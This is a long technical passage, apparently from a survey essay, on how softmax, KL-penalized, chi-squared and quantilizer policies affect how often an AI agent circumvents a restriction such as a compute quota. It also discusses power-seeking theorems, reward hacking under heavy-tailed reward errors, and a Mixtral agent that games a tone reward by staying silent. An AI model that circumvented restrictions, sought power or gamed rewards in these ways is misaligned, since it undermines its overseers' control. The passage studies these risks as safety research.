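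Discounting weakens the effect. With a discount factor of 0.99, the thousand gains are worth a total of 0.1 at the time of the decision, and the agent edits the file 73.1% of the time. With a factor of 0.999, they are worth 0.63, and the agent edits the file 99.8% of the time. Extending an agent's planning horizon can therefore affect its choices in much the same way as lowering its temperature.

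That calculation assumes the agent adds up expected utility alone. Methods such as soft actor-critic also count the entropy of the agent's later choices. The value of a situation is then

$$V=\tau\log\sum_a\exp\big(Q(a)/\tau\big),$$

where $Q(a)$ is the long-run value of action $a$, including its effect on later situations. Pitis interprets the entropy term as a premium for being able to choose, compared with having the same outcomes imposed by chance.

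This premium gives an agent that values future entropy a reason to remove restrictions on its choices, even when removing them has no other benefit. Suppose the enforced quota leaves the agent one way to run each job, and removing the quota gives it two equally good ways. Each later job then adds $\tau\log 2$ to the value of removing the quota. Without discounting, 1,000 jobs add $1{,}000\,\tau\log 2$. Dividing by $\tau$ gives log-odds of 693 at every temperature, because the premium grows in proportion to the temperature. The agent is practically certain to remove the quota, although doing so finishes no extra jobs. The effect is smaller if the restricted agent already has many options. For example, going from ten to eleven adds log-odds of 95 over 1,000 jobs.

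### Actions with no gain, or a loss

A softmax policy gives every available action some probability, including those that lower expected utility. A penalty slightly larger than the gain therefore barely changes its choices, though the same penalty would make an exact maximizer comply every time. At a temperature of 0.1, a penalty of 0.0011 lowers the computing agent's rate of ignoring the quota from 50.25% to 49.98%.

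Repetition makes this worse. An agent that breaks a rule with a probability of only 0.1% per decision has a 63% chance of breaking it at least once in 1,000 decisions, and one violation is enough to matter if the act is irreversible. To keep the chance of any violation over 1,000 jobs below 1%, the log-odds of a violation on each job must be below about −11.5. At a temperature of 0.1, the penalty then has to exceed the gain by about 1.15, which is more than a finished job is worth.

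Lowering the temperature can make an inferior action more likely before making it less likely. Helzner shows that as the temperature falls, an action's probability rises for as long as its value exceeds the average value of the agent's current choices, and falls after that. Suppose complying with a restriction is worth 1, a single action that circumvents it is worth 0.9, and 98 useless actions are worth 0. At a very high temperature, the agent picks almost at random and circumvents the restriction about 1% of the time. At a temperature of 0.15, it has mostly stopped choosing useless actions and circumvents the restriction 31% of the time. That rate falls to 12% at 0.05 and below 0.01% at 0.01. An agent that is becoming more competent could therefore go through a stage where it circumvents restrictions more often, even though complying is always its best option.

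### Power-seeking without exact maximization

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, proves that the number of options also matters across whole classes of goals. In its Pac-Man example, going left leads to death and going right leads to a cherry or an apple, so the outcomes on the right contain two copies of the outcome on the left. If one set of outcomes contains $n$ copies of another, then among all the ways to arrange the same utilities over the outcomes, those that make the agent more likely to choose from the larger set outnumber those that make the smaller set more likely by at least $n$ to one.

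The proof covers any rule whose probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the options, including Boltzmann choice, satisficing and picking at random. It covers an agent that tries to minimize its utility too, since there are also more ways for a fruit to be the worst outcome than for death to be.

Raising the temperature can strengthen the tendency to favor survival. In the Pac-Man example, a Boltzmann agent favors survival in only four of the six arrangements at a temperature of 1, but in all six above a temperature of about 10.4. At a temperature of 20, it survives 58% of the time even when death is worth 10. As in the red-bus/blue-bus problem, this happens because the agent barely distinguishes among the three outcomes, and two of them require survival.

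"Most" in the theorem refers to a count of rearranged utility functions, regardless of how likely developers are to produce each one. The count also treats a 51% to 49% preference the same as a 99% to 1% preference, so it gives the direction of a tendency but not its strength. Turner and Tadepalli state that they have not proved that anyone will build a power-seeking AI. Their result isn't a cause for concern, for example, if the AI's goals match human interests, or if no change to its goals would redirect it toward outcomes that require power. DQN, an early game-playing system, is an example of the second case. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, it explored too poorly to leave the first room, whatever reward it received. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be easier to redirect.

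### Softened choice over whole plans

An agent can also apply softmax to complete plans instead of single actions. A commenter called DaemonicSigil proposed such a design, named ThermodynamicBot, in a LessWrong discussion titled *Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to Be Adversarially Robust?* The bot has a detailed model of the world and samples a history $h$, meaning a whole course of future events, with probability

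$$P(h)=\frac{\exp(U(h)/T)}{\sum_{h'}\exp(U(h')/T)},$$

where $T$ is a small temperature. It then takes the actions that belong to the history it drew.

The discussion was about utility functions with errors. In its main example, developers train an agent to value diamonds, but its learned value function gives equal credit to "liemonds", a fake that is much easier to produce in bulk. An exact maximizer that considered every plan would make liemonds. ThermodynamicBot softens the choice but still weights every plan according to its score, so the plans that exploit the error receive very large weights.

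How often the bot chooses an exploitative plan depends on how much higher such plans score and how heavily ordinary plans outnumber them. If an exploitative plan scores 10 temperature units above an ordinary one, the bot is 22,026 times as likely to choose it. But if there are a million ordinary plans for each exploitative one, the bot still chooses an exploitative plan only about 2% of the time. At the same ratio, the two groups are equally likely when the advantage is 13.8 units, and the bot chooses an exploitative plan 99.8% of the time when it is 20. Having many more ordinary plans therefore protects against slight errors in the utility function, but not against errors worth more than $\tau$ times the logarithm of the ratio. Since $T$ is small in the proposal, a modest error may be enough to exceed this threshold.

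Another commenter, cfoster0, accepted that such an agent would need a utility function without exploitable errors, but doubted that anyone would build the agent. Scoring every possible history takes far too much computation, and cfoster0 also thought it a fragile way to plan. DaemonicSigil replied that the calculation is efficient for some kinds of world model. An approximation that used less computation would miss some plans, but there is no reason to expect it to miss exactly the harmful ones.

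As an alternative, cfoster0 suggested drawing plans from a learned generator and scoring only those. By analogy, someone could use a program that generates realistic pictures of faces to draw 10,000 pictures, then keep the five that a flawed face detector rates highest. Those five would almost certainly still be pictures of faces. Some images that aren't faces would score much higher, but the generator seldom produces them. An agent built this way can tolerate errors in its utility function as long as its generator rarely produces plans that exploit them.

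## KL-penalized policies: the part played by the starting policy

At a high temperature, a softmax policy ignores the quota about half the time, because it gives the two actions equal weight before adjusting for their utilities. A KL-penalized policy instead adjusts the probabilities of its starting model, which might ignore a quota on one job in a thousand, or one in a million.

### Deriving the policy

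The quantity to maximize is expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy $\pi_0$. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms gives

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\Big[R(a)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\Big]=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

where

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_0(a)\exp(R(a)/\beta)}{Z}$$

and $Z$ is the sum that makes these probabilities add up to one. Since $Z$ is the same for every policy, the only way to raise the total is to reduce the divergence from $\pi^*$. That divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives this proof and draws a further conclusion from it. If a model can represent only some policies, the best of them is the one with the smallest divergence from $\pi^*$.

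*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that subtracting the divergence is the same as adding an entropy bonus and the average of $\log\pi_0(a)$. A KL-penalized policy is therefore a softmax policy with temperature $\beta$, in which each action's utility is $R(a)+\beta\log\pi_0(a)$. This puts actions that the starting model rarely takes at a disadvantage. If the starting model ignores the quota 0.1% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.1, the disadvantage relative to complying is 0.69, which is 690 times the gain of 0.001.

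Now let $c$ be the circumventing action and $k$ the best compliant one. Dividing their probabilities cancels $Z$, and taking logarithms leaves

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(c)}{\pi^*(k)}=\log\frac{\pi_0(c)}{\pi_0(k)}+\frac{\Delta}{\beta}.$$

Training adds $\Delta/\beta$ to the starting log-odds. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) bases its analysis on this equation.

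The starting policy also removes the red-bus/blue-bus problem. Plain softmax gives nine equally good routes around a restriction nine times the total weight of one, even if they are only variants of the same route. Under a KL-penalized policy, the variants share the original route's starting probability, so nine routes that together start at 0.1% end up exactly as likely in total as one equally good route that starts at 0.1%.

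### The gain that makes circumvention the likelier choice

With two actions, write $\pi_0$ for the starting probability of the circumventing one. The two become equally likely when $\Delta/\beta$ cancels the starting log-odds, which happens at a gain of

$$\Delta^*=\beta\ln\frac{1-\pi_0}{\pi_0}.$$

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the general form of this condition on an artificial problem with two groups of good answers. Each answer in the first group had a reward of 0.75 and a starting probability of about 1.7%, and each answer in the second had a reward of 1 and a starting probability of about 0.26%. The equation predicts that the policy will start to favor the rarer, higher-reward answers when $\beta$ falls below about 0.13. In their test, the switch happened between 0.15 and 0.10.

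For a starting rate of 0.1%, the logarithm is 6.9. With the usual gain of 0.001, the computing agent behaves as follows:

| KL coefficient β | Gain needed for an even chance, Δ* | Probability of ignoring the quota | Chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 independent jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.101% | 64% |
| 0.01 | 0.069 | 0.111% | 67% |
| 0.001 | 0.0069 | 0.27% | 93% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00069 | 96% | practically 100% |

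At a coefficient of 0.1, the gain barely affects the agent's behavior on any one job, but the agent still has a 64% chance of ignoring the quota at least once in 1,000 jobs. Nearly all of that risk comes from the starting model, which would have had a 63% chance without the training. Training with a strong penalty preserves whatever the starting model does, good or bad. While the gain is positive, no choice of $\beta$ can bring the rate below the starting rate, so a lower rate requires a starting model that breaks the rule less often.

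Making circumvention rarer in the starting policy gives only logarithmic protection. Reducing its probability a thousandfold, from one in a thousand to one in a million, only doubles $\Delta^*$, from $6.9\beta$ to $13.8\beta$. Halving $\beta$ cancels that increase.

An entropy bonus weakens the protection further. When developers add one with coefficient $\eta$ to the KL penalty, GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy becomes

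$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_0(a)^{\beta/(\beta+\eta)}\exp\Big(\frac{R(a)}{\beta+\eta}\Big).$$

The exponent on $\pi_0$ flattens the starting policy. If both coefficients are 0.1, the computing agent ignores the quota 3.1% of the time instead of 0.1%, even though the rewards have less influence. An exploration bonus can therefore increase the rate of a rare violation far more than the gain does.

### The policy as a Bayesian posterior

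The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by a likelihood and rescales. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) takes the starting model as the prior and treats "this output is optimal" as an observed event whose likelihood grows exponentially with the reward. The KL-penalized optimum is then the posterior. Training approximates it by variational inference, searching the policies a model can represent for the one closest to the posterior.

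In these terms, the gain is evidence for ignoring the quota. At $\beta=0.1$ it multiplies the odds by 1.01, which barely changes them. At $\beta=0.0001$ it multiplies them by 22,026, which turns a prior probability of one in a thousand into odds of about 22 to 1 in favor. This interpretation describes the form of the optimal policy and doesn't imply that the model reasons about probabilities when it acts.

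A prior of exactly zero stays zero whatever the evidence. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, reach a similar conclusion about a training method that aims at an exponential tilt of a frozen reference model. Such a tilt can preserve or reweight kinds of behavior already in the reference but can't create new ones. Language models normally give every sequence of tokens some probability, though, so in practice what matters is how small the starting probability is.

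### When the coefficient is small

The ratio of two outputs' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues take two outputs with equal starting probabilities, a reward gap of 0.1 and a KL coefficient of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. The better output becomes $e^{100}$, or more than $10^{43}$, times as likely as the other. Their 2026 project page says that a coefficient this low leaves effectively a single solution. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes instead that a KL penalty prevents collapse, because every output with a positive starting probability keeps a positive probability. Both results are correct, but an output with a probability below $10^{-43}$ will never appear in practice.

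The phrase "effectively a single solution" applies when rewards differ by many times $\beta$. The quota gain equals $\beta$ when the coefficient is 0.001, so it multiplies the odds by only 2.7. If two outputs have exactly the same reward, the optimum keeps their starting ratio at every coefficient, so lowering $\beta$ can't promote a rare correct answer over a common one with the same reward.

Training doesn't always reproduce this. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to output either 1 or 2 at random, with the same reward for both. Across several coefficients and random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model favored. Unless the starting model already favored one answer extremely strongly, the optimum doesn't explain such a complete collapse, and the training process must have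 contributed. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* reports a smaller test that matched the formula better. A standard reward-training algorithm chose among 100 actions and kept both of two equally rewarded groups at every positive coefficient.

Some remedies for collapse would also remove the protection that comes from a harmful action being rare in the starting policy. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of every output above a quality threshold by an amount that offsets its low starting probability, so that all good outputs become equally likely. In the 1-or-2 task, many runs then produced both answers in nearly equal numbers. If developers applied this method to the computing agent with a threshold of 0.98, both ways of running a job would pass, and the probability of ignoring the quota would rise from 0.1% to 50%. *Expected Return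 Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, so the policy comes to choose outcomes in proportion to their rewards. With no KL penalty, and with the two actions counted as separate outcomes, the probability of ignoring the quota would again be about 50%. Diversity is useful when all the high-scoring outputs are acceptable, but here one of them breaks a rule that the reward leaves out.

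### Rewards of zero or one

Developers often train models on mathematics or programming with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The effect of a low KL coefficient then depends on where the uncertainty about success comes from.

If a job succeeds or fails because of chance events after the agent acts, complying with the quota has an expected reward of 0.990 and ignoring it has 0.991. A low coefficient $\beta$ magnifies this difference, as in the table above. The result changes if success depends entirely on the program the agent writes, with 99.0% of its compliant programs working and 99.1% of its quota-breaking ones. Every working program then has the same reward, 1, so as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the starting model with its failures removed, which Dymetman calls the filtered model. From a starting rate of 0.1%, the filtered model ignores the quota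 0.1001% of the time. The average success rates are the same in both cases, but in the second the agent can succeed every time while complying, so it has almost no reason to change how often it complies.

This result requires a model that can represent the filtered policy. Dymetman tested a model that can't, using sequences of three tokens drawn from a vocabulary of three. Of the 27 possible sequences, the nine whose first and last tokens match earn a reward of 1. The starting model produces a valid sequence about 35% of the time. The trained model is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it. It chooses the last token without access to the first, so it can't match them in general.

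| KL coefficient β | What the trained model produces |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 on 37% of attempts, with the rest spread over many sequences |
| 0.2 | 000, 111 and 222 on a combined 97% |
| 0.1 | 000 on 97% |
| 0.01 | 000 on 99.6% |

The filtered model would give about 49% of the probability to the six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222, but the trained model gives them almost none. At small KL coefficients, the trained model's distribution is nearly twice as far from the filtered model as the closest bigram policy that Dymetman found. All nine valid sequences have the same reward, so a difference in reward cannot explain why the trained model gives one of them nearly all the probability.

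This happens because a slightly higher success rate outweighs almost any divergence from the starting model when $\beta$ is small, so the objective in effect performs exact maximization over whole policies. Among the policies that remain available, it favors one that repeats a single valid sequence, which is easy to represent and succeeds almost every time, over a varied one, which makes mistakes. Something similar could happen with restrictions. If a model has to keep track of a quota from much earlier in its instructions to comply with a restriction, but not to circumvent it, a limited model might succeed more reliably by always circumventing it. The log-odds equation would then underestimate the effect of a small gain.

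It is unclear how much this matters for large language models, which can represent far more than a bigram model. Dymetman cites proofs that even some simple requirements lead to filtered models that standard language models can't represent. A model able to represent the filtered policy also collapsed when training began with a very small coefficient, so limited capacity isn't the only cause of collapse. Starting instead from a solution for a moderate coefficient reduced the problem considerably.

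The coefficient alone is also a poor guide to how strongly training will favor success. A 90% success rate at the optimum requires a $\beta$ of 0.23 if the starting model succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time.

### Large errors in the reward

So far the reward has been accurate except that it omits the quota. A learned reward model can also make mistakes, and developers use the KL penalty partly to keep the policy near outputs that the reward model scores accurately. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the size of the error grows.

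This happens because an action with a tiny starting probability $\pi_0$ needs a gain of $\Delta^* \approx \beta\ln(1/\pi_0)$ to become likely. As $\pi_0$ shrinks, the gain and this threshold grow at comparable rates if extreme rewards are exponentially rare, but the gain eventually grows much faster if rewards are heavy-tailed.

The proof constructs a policy that seldom does anything unusual. Choose a very high reward level $t$, and increase the probability of exceeding it to $c/t$, for some fixed number $c$. The average reward then rises by roughly $c$ or more. The divergence is approximately

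$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P_0(R>t)},$$

where $P_0(R>t)$ is the starting policy's probability of exceeding $t$. Under an exponential tail the logarithm grows in proportion to $t$, so the divergence doesn't vanish. Under a heavy tail it grows more slowly, and the divergence shrinks to zero as $t$ increases.

Suppose the starting policy's reward exceeds any $t$ above 1 with probability $1/t^3$. It then exceeds 10,000 once in a trillion attempts. A policy that exceeds 10,000 once in a thousand attempts has an average reward about 15 higher than the starting policy's, at a KL divergence of only 0.02 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). A policy that exceeds a million once in 100,000 attempts has about the same gain at a divergence of 0.0003 nats. If the high rewards are errors, neither policy is more useful than the starting one.

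Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty increases true utility without limit if the errors and true utility are independent, both are light-tailed, and utility has no upper bound. With independence, the weight $\exp(R/\beta)$ splits into one factor for the error and another for the utility, so favoring high rewards also favors useful actions. They acknowledge that real reward models seem to violate independence.

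To test whether rewards are light-tailed or heavy-tailed, the researchers sampled tens of thousands of token sequences and scored them with two open reward models. The distributions looked mostly light-tailed, with one ambiguous result. The researchers also searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03 but increase the KL divergence from the starting policy by more than 13 nats, so it did not offer a way to get a high reward while staying close to that policy. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and future reward models may differ.

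This failure can't occur when the reward is bounded, as it is for a computing agent whose reward lies between 0 and 1. But bounding the reward is a drawback where extreme outcomes are real. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid losses beyond the cap.

### Starting policies that imitate people

Using a KL penalty also means treating the starting policy as a good standard of behavior. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, examine the case where the starting policy is a prediction of what trusted people would do. A trained policy can be close to that prediction without being close to the people. Suppose the people never ignore a quota, but a model trained on their behavior gives this a probability of 0.1% because its training data can't rule it out. The model is an excellent imitation by the usual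 measure, the divergence of the people from the model, which is only 0.001. A trained policy that also ignores the quota 0.1% of the time has no divergence from the model, but its divergence from the people is infinite because they never ignore the quota.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives more prior weight to hypotheses with shorter programs. Any hypothesis that fits the data can be altered by adding a clause to its program that, after some event that has never happened before, searches for a policy with nearly the highest possible reward and follows it. The altered program makes the same predictions as the original until the event occurs, so past data cannot be evidence for one over the other. If the clause takes 30 more bits of code, the altered program has at least $2^{-30}$ of the original's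 weight, about one part in a billion. After the event, a policy can therefore switch to reward-seeking with a total KL divergence from the imitator of at most 30 bits, or 20.8 nats, however long it continues and however safely the people behaved.

The penalty is small because the agent incurs it only once. If an imitator treated each job as a separate event with a 0.1% chance of a violation, ignoring the quota on 10,000 jobs in a row would produce a KL divergence of 69,000 nats. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty would be 6,900, against a total gain of 10. Under the Bayesian imitator, the penalty for the same behavior is at most 2.1, so the gain exceeds it after about 2,100 jobs. A gain of 0.001 per job, harmless on any single job, can therefore determine the agent's behavior over a long deployment.

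More training data helps surprisingly little. Data can rule out only behavior that follows events that have already happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

An experiment with a real language model, Mixtral, tested for the same pattern. An agent wrote the teacher's side of a conversation and received reward when the student's replies had a positive tone. The starting policy was Mixtral itself, and a hard limit kept the agent's total divergence from it to 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens. With the 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the scoring model counted each empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, after which continued silence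 added almost none. With the 10-nat limit, the agent was silent less consistently. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it rated the untrained model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

A divergence of 10 nats means the starting model would produce the behavior in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence, so the model probably overestimated how often people behave this way. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can redirect an imitator to a simple, unhumanlike habit with little KL divergence. It doesn't test the whole theorem, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, and Mixtral is far from an ideal Bayesian.

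The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator. Suppose three plausible models of the people put the chance of ignoring the quota at 0, 0.01% and 0.29%. A Bayesian imitator that gives them equal weight would average these to 0.1%, whereas the pessimistic imitator uses the lowest figure, 0. If one of the plausible models is correct, limiting the agent's divergence from this imitator is at least as strict as setting the same limit on its divergence from the people themselves. The lowest figures for all the actions may add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help. No one yet has a practical way to build this imitator at scale, and staying close to human behavior would also limit how far the agent could surpass people.

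### Other ways to stay near the starting policy

Cohen and colleagues limited the divergence instead of applying a fixed penalty, and some developers adjust $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near a target. This changes the response to small gains. Suppose that the computing agent can diverge from its starting policy only in its choice about the quota, which the starting policy ignores 0.1% of the time. A limit of 0.01 nats lets the agent ignore the quota 0.8% of the time, a limit of 1 nat 22% of the time, and a limit of 6.9 nats every time. The agent will diverge as far as the limit allows for any positive gain, even one of a millionth, because divergence within the limit carries no penalty. If other choices offer larger gains, the agent will use more of the allowed divergence on them and less on the quota.

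The kind of divergence matters as well. One alternative is forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$, which reverses the two policies. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the best policy then has the form

$$\pi(a)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(a)}{\Lambda-R(a)},$$

where $\Lambda$ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting both probabilities to one half gives $\Delta^*=2\beta(1-2\pi_0)$. However rare circumvention is at the start, a gain of $2\beta$ is enough to make it the likelier choice. The best policy can even give probability to an action that the starting policy never takes, if its reward exceeds that of every action the starting policy does take.

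A chi-squared penalty goes the other way. It charges $\beta$ times the sum of $(\pi(a)-\pi_0(a))^2/\pi_0(a)$, so large increases in rare actions become very expensive. With two actions, the probability of circumventing is

$$\pi_0+\frac{\Delta\,\pi_0(1-\pi_0)}{2\beta}$$

within the limits of 0 and 1. It rises in a straight line with the gain instead of exponentially. From a starting rate of 0.1% and with a gain of 0.001, the three penalties compare as follows:

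| Penalty | β = 0.1 | β = 0.001 | β = 0.0001 | Gain needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.101% | 0.27% | 96% | 6.9β |
| Forward KL | 0.101% | 3.2% | 90% | 2.0β |
| Chi-squared | 0.1005% | 0.15% | 0.60% | 999β |

The chi-squared penalty also works for some heavy-tailed errors. The average reward can increase by at most the square root of the product of the divergence and the reward's variance under the starting policy. In the example where rewards exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, that variance is 0.75, so a chi-squared divergence of 0.01 limits the increase to at most 0.09. Under the KL penalty, the average reward could increase by 15 with only slightly more divergence.

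Chi-squared belongs to the Tsallis family of divergences, which also includes KL as a limiting case. The corresponding Tsallis entropy can replace the usual entropy in a softmax policy. With two actions and no reference policy, the probability of circumventing becomes $\tfrac12+\Delta/(4\tau)$. This agrees with softmax for small gains, but it reaches one at a gain of $2\tau$ and zero at a loss of $2\tau$, while softmax never reaches either. A probability of exactly zero helps when an agent has thousands of chances to make one serious mistake.

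Limiting total variation, the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others, works much less well. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit only optimal actions become more likely, even if the starting policy is perfectly trustworthy. With a limit of five percentage points, any positive gain from ignoring the quota would raise the computing agent's probability of ignoring it from 0.1% to 5.1%.

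Quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, respond only to the order of the actions. A quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and draws at random from the top fraction $q$ of the starting policy's probability. With $q=0.1$, the computing agent never ignores the quota if the gain is slightly negative, and ignores it 1% of the time if the gain is slightly positive. The jump at zero is as abrupt as an exact maximizer's but much smaller, and even a gain of a million wouldn't raise the figure above 1%. Since no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the starting policy, the expected value of any nonnegative measure of harm can't exceed $1/q$ times its expected value under that policy. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, Kwa's forum post, notes that this kind of cap still produces positive utility when heavy-tailed errors make a KL penalty fail.

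The strength of the guarantee depends on how rarely the starting policy ignores the quota. Over 1,000 separate jobs, a 1% violation rate makes at least one violation almost certain. If the starting policy ignored the quota once in a million jobs instead of once in a thousand, the same quantilizer would have a 1% chance of any violation over those 1,000 jobs.

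## Quantal response models in economics

Psychologists used the softmax rule to describe human choice long before engineers used it to build agents. In perception experiments, subjects judge which of two lights is brighter or which of two sounds is louder. They seldom err when one signal is much stronger, but their accuracy falls to nearly one half as the difference shrinks to zero. *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2005) traces economists' models of noisy choice to this research. Economists replace brightness with expected payoff and use the term quantal response for the resulting pattern, in which people choose better options more often, but not always. They usually measure sensitivity to payoffs with a precision parameter $\lambda$, which equals $1/\tau$ in the softmax (or logit) form.

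### Luce's axiom

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed independence of irrelevant alternatives as a benchmark for choice. If it holds, each option has a value $v$ such that people choose it with probability $e^{v}$ divided by the sum of $e^{v}$ over all the options. Matějka and McKay restate this result in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*. The value $v$ is only a number that reproduces the choices, and the axiom doesn't make it an expected utility, so Pitis needed a further condition about utility differences to derive softmax.

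Luce's simplest rule, the ratio rule, makes the probability of an option its payoff divided by the total, so payoffs of 2 and 1 give the better option two choices in three. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, point out that the rule breaks down when payoffs are negative and that adding a constant to every payoff changes the probabilities. With 10 added to both payoffs, the better option's share falls from 67% to 52%. Using exponentials of the payoffs removes both problems and gives the softmax rule. Unlike the softmax rule, though, the ratio rule gives the same probabilities when every payoff is multiplied by the same number.

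### Exact maximization with noisy valuations

Economists more often derive the logit formula from random utility, an approach Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s. Suppose a person values action $a$ at $U(a)+\tau\varepsilon_a$, with a new error $\varepsilon_a$ for each action on each occasion, and always takes the action with the highest total. The errors are independent and follow the extreme-value (or Gumbel) distribution, in which the probability of an error below $x$ is $\exp(-e^{-x})$.

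Fix the error on action $a$ at $x$. Another action $b$ then scores lower than $a$ with probability

$$\exp\!\big(-e^{-x}\,e^{(U(b)-U(a))/\tau}\big).$$

Multiplying these probabilities over all the other actions, weighting by the density of $x$, which is $e^{-x}\exp(-e^{-x})$, and substituting $t=e^{-x}$ gives

$$\pi(a)=\int_0^\infty \exp\!\Big(-t\sum_b e^{(U(b)-U(a))/\tau}\Big)dt=\frac{1}{\sum_b e^{(U(b)-U(a))/\tau}}.$$

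Independent errors added to utility produce the logit formula, which is the softmax rule, when they follow the extreme-value distribution. Matějka and McKay report that McFadden and Yellott proved the converse, that no other distribution of such errors produces this formula. Matějka and McKay add that no one has a clear economic or psychological reason why human errors should follow the extreme-value distribution.

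A soft chooser can therefore be an exact maximizer with noisy valuations. At a temperature of 0.1, the difference between the errors on two actions has a standard deviation of 0.18, about 180 times the gain of 0.001 from ignoring the quota. The computing agent ignores the quota whenever doing so looks better, which happens on 50.25% of jobs, so it never knowingly gives up a gain. An agent that earns a bonus for entropy chooses with the same frequencies but knowingly gives up gains because it values the randomness.

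With more time to think, the noisy maximizer could value both actions repeatedly and average the results. If its errors were independent, averaging about 33,000 valuations of each action would shrink the noise to the size of the gain, and the agent would then ignore the quota on 84% of jobs. The agent with the entropy bonus would still ignore it on 50.25% of jobs, however carefully it measured the gain.

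It also matters whether the noisy agent draws new errors for each job. If each copy of the agent drew its errors once and kept them, about half the copies would ignore the quota on every job and the rest would never ignore it. The average over many copies would still be 50.25%, but most pairs of decisions by one copy would no longer be independent.

Other kinds of noise give nearly the same response to small gains. Normally distributed errors give the probit model, which is also standard in economics. If the difference between the errors has a standard deviation of about $1.6\tau$, the probability of choosing the better action starts to rise from one half at the same rate as under softmax with temperature $\tau$, so the probit chooser's effective temperature is $\tau$. But at a gain of ten temperature units, softmax picks the worse action about once in 22,000 choices and the probit chooser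 about once in five billion. A good fit to choices with small gains therefore can't establish how often an agent would make a rare mistake with a large loss.

### Paying for information

Random utility models don't explain the noise. Matějka and McKay derive it from rational inattention, a framework that the economist Christopher Sims introduced, in which acquiring information reduces utility. A person starts with beliefs about what each action is worth, can acquire any information about the true payoffs, and then takes the action that looks best. This information lowers the person's utility by $\tau$ for each unit by which it is expected to reduce the entropy of their beliefs. One can picture this as a fixed loss of utility for each yes-or-no question the person asks. Matějka and McKay write $\tau$ as $\lambda$, which other economists use for its inverse.

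Someone who buys information optimally never pays for details that won't affect the choice. The total cost then equals $\tau$ times the average KL divergence between the choice probabilities once the payoffs are fixed and the person's overall choice probabilities, $P^0$. The best strategy is

$$P(a\mid v)=\frac{P^0(a)\,e^{v_a/\tau}}{\sum_b P^0(b)\,e^{v_b/\tau}},$$

where $v_a$ is the true payoff of action $a$. This is the KL-penalized formula, with the price of information as the KL coefficient and the person's average behavior as the reference policy. If the person has no prior reason to distinguish the actions, $P^0$ is uniform and the formula becomes plain softmax. When information is free, the person maximizes exactly.

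Developers choose the reference policy before reward training starts, but here $P^0$ is part of the solution, and it can be exactly zero. Suppose ignoring the quota would raise the computing agent's chance of success by 0.1 on one job in five and lower it by 0.1 on the others. The agent can't tell the jobs apart without paying to investigate. Solving for $P^0$ gives:

| Price of information τ | Ignores the quota where it helps | Ignores the quota where it hurts |
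|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | never | never |
| 0.05 | 47% | 1.6% |
| 0.01 | 99.98% | 0.001% |

Above an information price of about 0.072, the agent doesn't look for jobs on which ignoring the quota would help, so it always complies. A plain softmax agent with a temperature of 0.1 and full knowledge of the payoffs would ignore the quota on 73% of the jobs where it helps and 27% of those where it hurts. Costly information can therefore make an agent comply perfectly, but only if the price is high enough and the agent expects ignoring the quota to lower its payoff on average.

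The model avoids the red-bus/blue-bus problem, because a person who knows in advance that two actions have the same payoff can ignore one of them. Unlike random utility models, it also allows an added option to make an existing one more likely to be chosen, since the new option can change which information is worth acquiring.

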